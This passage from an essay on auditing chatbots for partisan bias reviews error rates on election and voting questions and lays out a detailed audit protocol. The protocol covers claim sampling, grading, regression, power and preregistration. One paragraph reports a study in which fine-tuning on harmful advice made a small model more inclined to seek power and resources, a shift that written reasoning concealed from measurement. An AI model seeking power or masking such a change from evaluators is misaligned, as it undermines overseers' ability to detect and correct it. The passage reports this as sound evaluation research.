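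ChatGPT's other answers provide some evidence against that explanation. In reply to a question about political attacks, it was "unable to identify" any clear recent assassination with a left-wing motive. It mentioned Kirk's killing only to add that investigators had not confirmed a clear left-wing motive. So its answers expressed similar doubts about both motives, yet offered the killing as an example only of right-wing violence. This is the article's best evidence of a lean. It would be stronger if the reporters had asked two questions that differed only in the words "left-wing" and "right-wing", many times each.

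Some of the other errors look like ordinary confusion. Gemini described the killing, which happened in September 2025, as the only fatal right-wing terrorist incident in the first half of 2025. It had probably attached a finding about earlier attacks to the wrong event. Perplexity dated the murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, to June 2024, a year too early. It also labelled her murder right-wing while declining to call the attempts on Trump's life left-wing. The evidence about the attackers' motives differs from case to case, and the article disputes the label for Hortman's killer, so the different labels don't by themselves establish a double standard.

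After the reporters asked the companies for comment, Perplexity answered correctly and Gemini named Hortman's murder instead. Google said its engineers couldn't replicate the first answer. New reporting about Robinson, a manual correction or chance could each explain the changes. The article shows that three products gave a seriously misleading answer at least once, within weeks of the killing and while commentators were still arguing about the motive.

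### Errors on how to vote

De la Fuente and colleagues asked six chatbots questions that rarely favour a party, such as how to register or whether a voter can return a ballot by mail. They wrote 15 questions for each of ten states and asked each once in English and once in Spanish. They prepared full answers from official sources before classifying the replies. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise wrong. In Spanish, 55% were accurate and complete.

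The results suggest three causes of error. In Arizona, no chatbot gave fully correct answers more than 70% of the time, and the best and worst chatbots were only 23 points apart. Five of the six gave an old deadline for fixing a rejected signature. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the chatbots lacked up-to-date sources that were easy to find. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the models differed in ability. Failure to search was probably another cause, since only about a third of the answers without citations were complete.

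Such errors can affect the parties unequally even if the chatbot has no political lean. All six chatbots told Pennsylvania voters, in at least one of the two languages, that a wrong or missing date on the envelope could by itself disqualify a mail ballot. A court had ended that rule in 2025. Democrats in Pennsylvania vote by mail more than Republicans do, so the outdated answer could discourage more Democrats. An auditor who looked only at the effect might see bias against Democrats, although the error comes from the old rule.

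The same study included five leading questions per state that assumed a false or misleading claim, on subjects such as non-citizen voting and mail-ballot fraud. The chatbots rejected the claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in 1%. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading AI tools repeated false news claims 35% of the time. Newer models may explain part of the difference. Fact-checkers had also covered many of the election claims for years, and the chatbots did best on those.

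These refusals to endorse falsehoods don't show that the chatbots are even-handed. Republican politicians have made most of the claims, and the study had no comparable set of falsehoods popular with Democrats, such as the rumour that Elon Musk's satellites altered the 2024 vote count. It had no true claims of fraud either, so a chatbot that denied every such claim would have got a perfect score. Five of the six chatbots failed to reject a claim about the illegal collection of ballots in North Carolina. Hedging may have been more accurate than a flat denial, because officials there threw out a 2018 congressional result after finding that an operative working for the Republican had run such a scheme.

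The researchers caution that they ran each prompt only once, chose states with recent changes or controversies, and reached five of the six chatbots through an API. Their results are therefore a poor estimate of how often voters across the country get wrong answers.

The Dewey Square study found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers were outdated or inaccurate about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. If all the chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of the work through an API. The non-profit behind the study said it had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

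That study also found a possible way for politics to lead to factual errors. The chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources when the researchers asked about opponents' criticisms of candidates. If people ask more of these questions about one party's candidates, the chatbots could also make more errors about them. Bot Mutiny's account of the study gives no breakdown by party.

NPR ran a smaller test that did reverse the politics. Its reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and pressed five chatbots to name candidates. Meta AI, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT eventually gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative, and Gemini gave none to anyone. No chatbot ended up giving a list to only one side, but with so few attempts, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. OpenAI objected that the test deliberately tried to provoke this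 response and doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

The audits of voting questions also help to interpret the accuracy results from *NewsBench*.

| Chatbot | NewsBench: contains a factual error | ISD, in English: not fully accurate and complete | Dewey Square: outdated or inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 11% | About 1 in 10 |
| Gemini | 25% | 16% | ? |
| Claude | 41% | 36% | About 1 in 3 |
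| Grok | 43% | 34% | Not tested |

The audits define errors differently, and the first two columns cover different versions of Claude and Gemini. Even so, the chatbots that made the most errors about the news were also the least reliable on registration deadlines and ballot rules, where party should hardly matter. Claude's error rate was more than four times ChatGPT's on the news and more than three times ChatGPT's on voting procedures. Ordinary differences in reliability, or in how much detail the chatbots give, are therefore enough to explain most of the gap between them.

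## What would a rigorous attribution study need?

To trace a chatbot's political errors to a cause, researchers have to change one possible cause at a time and see which change removes the difference in errors between the parties. The seven audits mostly compared chatbots under a single set of conditions, so they could rank the chatbots but not explain the errors. The protocol below uses American parties, but researchers elsewhere could substitute their own country's parties.

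The protocol crosses four factors, so every level of each factor occurs together with every level of the others.

| Factor | Levels | How the team sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan valence | Favours Republicans, favours Democrats, favours neither | Ratings from a politically balanced panel |
| Truth | True, false | Random choice of which events to alter |
| Time | Before or after the model's measured cutoff | Event date, leaving out three months on either side |
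| Search | Off, live, fixed documents | System settings and supplied reports |

This makes 36 combinations, but each claim can go through all three search conditions, so the team needs only 12 kinds of claim. With live search, the system decides whether to search. With fixed documents, search is off and the prompt contains reports the team has chosen. The reports should agree in only half of these prompts, and one should contradict the rest in the other half, because models make few errors when the documents are clear.

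### Drawing events from a fixed list

The choice of events can decide the result. Clemm von Hohenberg (2023), in *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, reanalysed an experiment in which Clinton supporters had told true headlines from false ones better than Trump supporters had. Clemm von Hohenberg drew 16 of the experiment's 24 headlines at random, 500 times, keeping the same balance of true and false and of left and right each time. The Clinton supporters' advantage was statistically significant in only 49.2% of the draws.

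A rigorous study would define a population of news and sample from it. Clemm von Hohenberg collected 775,282 articles from Google News and 710 items from fact-checking sites, drew 40 at random from each collection, and replaced any that were not political or could not be checked. All 40 Google News items were true and 31 of the 40 fact-checked items were false, so a model could have used style as a clue to whether an item was true.

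Auditors can avoid this by writing the false claims themselves. They would take a fixed list, such as every story that two news agencies filed in a given period, and draw the same number of events from each month. They would then pick half the events at random and change one decisive detail in each, such as whether a bill passed. True and false claims would then come from the same sources and differ only by chance in subject and style.

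Changing a detail can also change which party a claim helps, so the panel should rate the final wording. Clemm von Hohenberg asked 385 raters, balanced by ideology, to assume that each item was accurate and rate whether it favoured liberals or conservatives. These ratings can go out of date. When Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) reused older headlines in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, they had 150 people rate 96 of them again and dropped those close to the midpoint. In *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) offer their own pretest of headlines as an example of best practice. A bias audit should go further and keep a political claim only if the panel's Republicans and Democrats agree on which side it helps.

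The team then needs to match each political event with a non-political one that is similar in date, early coverage, surprise, violence and fame. If the team altered the political event to make a false claim, it should alter the match too. For a random tenth of the events, the team should find two more matches per event to measure how much the result depends on the choice of match. The team has to finish all of this before it asks any chatbot a question.

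### Asking the questions

The team should ask about each claim in more than one way, including a reversed version. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 89 political statements, each in three wordings and with ten different introductions. They ran every combination three times, which produced 88,110 answers. GPT-4 wrote two new wordings of each statement, and one of the researchers checked all 178 and found only two faulty.

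The researchers used an AI classifier to label the answers and dropped the third it was least confident about. This would be risky in a bias audit, because if a chatbot hedges more about one party, dropping unclear answers could remove the difference the audit is meant to measure.

The team should ask each question in a new conversation and mix the two parties' questions in random order over the same few days. Suzgun and colleagues ran all six of their chatbots in parallel so that the state of the web would be similar for each. The team should also request a dated model version where one exists, because companies update models without renaming them.

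Repeated runs help less than people tend to expect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average score by a third, and four cut it by half. Even unlimited runs can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions the researcher happened to choose.

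Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, where the model always picks its most likely word, even though this would take fewer runs. At zero, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. In the same example, this triples the variance that no number of runs can remove. The team should leave the temperature where ordinary users have it.

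Many models can reason in writing before they answer, and turning this on can hide a change in behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) describes a small model trained on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. The training made the model more inclined to seek power and resources. With reasoning off, its rate of acceptable answers about power and resources was 30 percentage points lower than after training on good advice. With reasoning on, the difference was about one point. Nobody has shown that reasoning hides a partisan lean in the same way, but the result is a good reason to run at least part of the audit with reasoning both on and off.

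### Grading the answers

Graders should put each answer into one of five categories: correct, wrong, denial, admitted ignorance or refusal. "Wrong" covers outdated or invented answers about true claims and answers that accept false claims. The graders work from a written answer key and don't see the chatbot's name, the search condition or the panel's ratings.

How much the choice of AI grader matters depends partly on whether the grader's mistakes cancel out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score on a safety test. Graders' disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%, and the wording of the prompt less than 0.5%. In Kaplan's study, the grader accounted for only 2–16% of the variability, but Kaplan used one grader to compare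 two versions of a model on the same questions, so any constant mistake cancelled out. In a comparison of parties, the grader's mistakes cancel only if it treats both parties alike, which the team can't assume.

The team should therefore use at least three AI graders from different companies. In Messing's projections for the safety test, using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts and eight repeated runs cut the error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

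People should also grade a random sample of answers about claims favouring each party, so that the team can correct the AI grades. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that supports such corrections. Suppose the AI graders find errors in 26% of answers about Republican-favouring claims and 20% of those about Democratic-favouring ones. If the human grades show that the AI graders overstated the first rate by 5 percentage points and the second by 1, the corrected rates are 21% and 19%, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 2.

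The correction's precision depends on the number of human grades. If human and AI grades differ on a tenth of the answers, 400 human grades per party leave each correction uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way. With the software's minimum of 15, the uncertainty is about 16 points either way.

### The main regression

A logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together change the odds of an outcome, can analyse all the conditions at once. Here the outcome is whether the model accepts a claim as true. If p is the probability that it does, then

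ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁T + b₂P + b₃S + b₄PS + b₅TP + b₆TS + b₇TPS + time and search terms + event + phrasing

T is ½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one. P is 1 for a political claim and 0 for a non-political match. S is ½ for claims that favour Republicans and for their matches, and −½ for claims that favour Democrats and for theirs. Time is −½ before the cutoff and ½ after it, and the baseline for search is fixed documents. The time and search terms include interactions with all the others, so an effect can differ between conditions.

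| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| T | How well does the model separate true from false non-political claims? |
| P | Is it less willing to accept political claims in general? |
| S | Did the team find easier matches for one party? |
| P × S | Is it less willing to accept one party's claims, beyond any difference between the matches? |
| T × P × S | Is it worse at separating true from false for one party's claims? |
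| P × S × time | Does the partisan difference change after the cutoff? |
| P × S × search off | Does it change when the model relies on memory? |
| P × S × live search | Does it change when the system finds its own documents? |

The P × S term measures political bias because it compares the parties when the model has equally good documents about both. It is a difference-in-differences in the model's tendency to say "true". With live search, the same comparison also includes the effects of routing and retrieval.

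In the earlier signal-detection example, suppose Republicans are party B and the model treats both parties' matches alike. If the model has a higher threshold for claims that favour Republicans, P × S is −0.79 and T × P × S is only 0.04. If it is instead worse at telling true from false among those claims, P × S is 0 and T × P × S is −1.53.

Sultan and colleagues used a closely related regression to study people. They asked 760 Americans to judge headlines, about half of them under a six-second limit. Under the limit, the coefficient for telling true from false fell from 1.44 to 1.17, but people's overall tendency to answer "true" did not clearly change. An advantage of their version, a probit regression, is that its coefficients are on the same scale as d' and c.

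The event and phrasing terms are random effects, which means the regression treats the events and phrasings as samples from larger sets. Without them, ten answers about one famous shooting would count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend regressions of this kind for AI tests in general. *New Report*, a summary by their agency, NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions, and notes that two models may differ on the first but not on the second. To support a claim that a chatbot is biased about politics, and not just about 500 particular events, a study needs to estimate accuracy on all similar questions.

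Refusals and admissions of ignorance need separate regressions with the same terms. The team should also rerun the main regression twice, counting these answers first as acceptances and then as rejections. If the coefficient on P × S changes sign, the main result depends too much on the questions the model didn't answer.

### How many events are enough?

The sample size depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. Take four cells: claims that favour Republicans, their matches, claims that favour Democrats, and their matches. Half of the claims in each cell are true, and the model gets 20% wrong throughout. One answer then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a difference-in-differences adds up the variance of all four cells. For n independent claims per cell and a difference of δ,

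n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.16 / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,000 claims per cell, or 8,000 in all. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 500 per cell. The higher threshold in the example lowers acceptance by 15 points for true claims and 10 for false ones, an average of 12.5, so the smaller study would probably detect that drop.

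Existing audits are far smaller than a rigorous study would need to be. At a 20% error rate, a test the size of Just Facts' has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between right-wing and left-wing falsehoods only if the gap is at least about 24 percentage points.

Asking about the same event in ten ways doesn't produce ten independent claims. If a model knows about the event, it will probably do well on most of the phrasings. The formula for this inflation comes from studies that sample whole groups, such as classes of students, and appears in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*:

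design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of phrasings and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same event. With ten phrasings and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5 times what it would be for ten independent answers, so the ten answers provide less information than two independent ones.

| Phrasings per event | Design effect | Events needed per cell | Answers needed per cell |
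|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 1,100 | 11,000 |

All four designs can detect a 5-point difference. Going from one phrasing to two cuts the number of events needed per cell by 500, but going from four to ten cuts it by only 150 and more than doubles the number of answers. Two phrasings, or perhaps three, are usually enough. An auditor who ignored the inflation would report a margin of error that is far too narrow. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one.

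Pairing, by contrast, reduces the number of claims needed. If errors on a political claim and its match have a correlation of r, subtracting one from the other reduces the variance by a fraction r. A correlation of 0.3 would cut the 2,000 claims per cell to 1,400, and a correlation of 0.5 to 1,000. (Miller's example gives a saving of a third for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula in the same paper implies a half.) Errors on claims about two different events may not correlate even at 0.3, however carefully the team matches the events.

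The correlation should be much higher for invented events in which only the party label changes. With a correlation of 0.8, about 200 such pairs could detect a 5-point difference between the labels. Kaplan's comparison of model versions shows how efficient pairing is. With 30 questions in six phrasings each, it could detect a shift of about 3 points in a model that nearly always gave the same kind of answer, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. An audit of real events is unlikely to be this precise, because the two parties' questions are about different things.

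A sensible study would therefore look for 10-point differences with real events and 5-point differences with invented ones. With two phrasings per event, it would need about 375 real events per cell, or 1,500 in all. Running each phrasing twice in each of the three search conditions would produce 18,000 answers per model, somewhat more than Forum AI collected from all four of its chatbots combined. Collecting that many answers is affordable, so the main difficulty would be finding, rating and matching the 1,500 events.

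These formulas give only a first estimate, because they leave out the differences in time and search. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, recommend simulating the whole study instead. The team would run a pilot, use it to generate many artificial datasets that contain a 10-point partisan difference, and count how often the regression detects it. The pilot's estimate of the difference would be a poor substitute for the 10-point figure, since estimates from small studies are often too large. Testing for an interaction, such as a 5-point partisan difference that exists only after the cutoff, would take about four times as many claims in total.

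### Fixing the analysis in advance

With so many models, search conditions and subgroups, some comparison will look partisan by chance. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The Python library *evalci* (2026) applies the standard Holm correction to every comparison between models, including any the researcher might prefer not to report. With ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.5% to count as significant, the next below 0.56%, and so on until one fails.

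Preregistration limits the problem further. Before asking the first question, the team files a dated plan with a public registry. The plan contains the list of events and the sampling rule, the matches, the answer key, the model versions, the regression, and the result that would support each diagnosis. It should also settle small choices that could change the conclusion. For example, *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* fixed in advance what to do when a participant accepted all or none of the claims in a group. The registry should keep the claims sealed until testing ends, so no company can correct its model's answers to them.

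A registered report offers stronger protection because a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect any data. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* is a registered report.

The plan should include two checks on the method. In a placebo test, the team randomly assigns the non-political events to two imaginary parties, runs the analysis, and repeats this many times. Only about 5% of the runs should show a significant difference. Kaplan ran a similar test by comparing 40 versions of models with themselves, and two of the 40 intervals for self-interested behaviour wrongly excluded zero, as expected by chance. In a positive control, the team instructs a model to demand stronger evidence for Republican claims and checks whether the study detects this bias. If it doesn't, failing to find bias in an ordinary chatbot is weak evidence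 that the chatbot is unbiased.

### How to support a claim of no bias

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a chatbot is unbiased. The study may have been too small, or the data too variable, to detect a difference that matters, as Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*.

To claim no meaningful bias, the team needs an equivalence test. The team first chooses the smallest partisan difference that would matter, as *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends. If that difference is 5 points, the team then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claims equivalence only when the whole interval lies between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests at 5% each.

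With 2,000 independent claims per cell, the interval extends 2.9 points on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 1 point gives an interval from −1.9 to 3.9, which supports the claim of no meaningful bias, but an estimate of 3 points gives an interval from about 0.1 to 5.9, which is too wide to support it. An estimate of 3 points also isn't significantly different from zero at the 5% level, so the result would be inconclusive. With 500 claims per cell, the interval extends 5.9 points each way, and even an estimate of zero could not support the claim. If a model had no partisan difference, the team would need about 2,200 claims per cell to have an 80% chance of showing that any difference is smaller than 5 points.

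Choosing 5 points is a judgement about how much unequal treatment is tolerable, and a company will be tempted to choose a wide range. Kaplan acknowledges that the study's own 5-point reference range was not fixed before the measurements. The plan also has to specify the scale. The regression estimates are in odds, so the team should convert them to percentage points before comparing them with the range.

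### What only developers can supply

An outside team can run most of this protocol, but it usually can't see whether a chatbot searched, which terms it used or which documents it received. A log of the search terms and every returned document would let the team separate routing from source selection in the product people use.

Developers could also supply a dated list of refusal rules and of changes to the chatbot's standing instructions. This list was missing in the Meta AI and America.gov cases. Counts of the training documents that mention each event would show whether the matched events were equally well covered.

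Earlier checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training, would help show where a partisan threshold came from. If P × S were near zero before the company tuned the model and clearly negative afterwards, tuning would be the likely cause. If it were already negative before tuning, the training text would be a better place to look. Faulborn and colleagues compared tuned and untuned versions of open models and found that the tuned versions generally leaned further left. They tested opinions, so the same comparison still needs to be done for factual errors.

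Untuned models answer questions poorly in conversation, so the team could instead measure the probability that each checkpoint assigns to "true" and "false" as the next word. This also removes the randomness of single answers, which is why Miller recommends it for tests that don't need written reasoning.

Companies have reasons to withhold this material, including users' privacy and trade secrets. But the team needs logs only for its own questions, not for real users' conversations, and the company could run the checkpoints itself on claims it receives at the time of testing. The team would still have to trust that the company ran the right checkpoint.

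### From results to a diagnosis

In the table, a gap means a difference between the parties that the non-political matches don't explain, unless it's labeled a raw gap.

| Diagnosis | Search off | Live search | Fixed documents | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | Raw gap, but none between events equally far from the cutoff | Little or no gap | No gap | Mostly outdated answers and admitted ignorance |
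| Uneven knowledge | More errors of both kinds about one party | Smaller gap | No gap | Other ways of asking reveal fewer known facts about that party |
| Routing | No gap | Gap | No gap | The gap disappears when the team forces every search |
| Slanted sources | No gap | Gap | No gap | The gap survives forced search, and the logs show worse documents about one party |
| General political caution | More rejections or refusals than for matches, equally for both parties | The same | The same | P is negative and P × S passes the equivalence test |
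| Partisan threshold | Gap | Gap | Gap | The model rejects more of one party's claims, true and false, and the gap follows the party label in invented reports |
| Undetermined | Any other pattern | Any other pattern | Any other pattern | Intervals too wide, or results that depend on the scale, the graders or the choice of matches |

If a gap appears with fixed documents, but only when the reports conflict, it could come from reasonable prior beliefs. To check, the team can add independent reports that agree and see whether the gap shrinks toward zero, as in the earlier example of the rational judge.

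Several causces can operate at once, so the team should report how much of the gap each step removes. Suppose that, with live search, a chatbot is 12 points less willing to accept claims that favour Republicans. Forcing it to search for every claim reduces the gap to 7 points, and supplying equally good documents reduces it to 3. Routing accounts for about 5 points and the choice of sources for about 4. With 2,000 claims per cell and a correlation of 0.8 between results in different search conditions, each of these two estimates has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. The remaining 3 points are the only part that could reflect a partisan threshold in the model itself, but their margin of error is 3.5 points, so the team would have to call that part undetermined.
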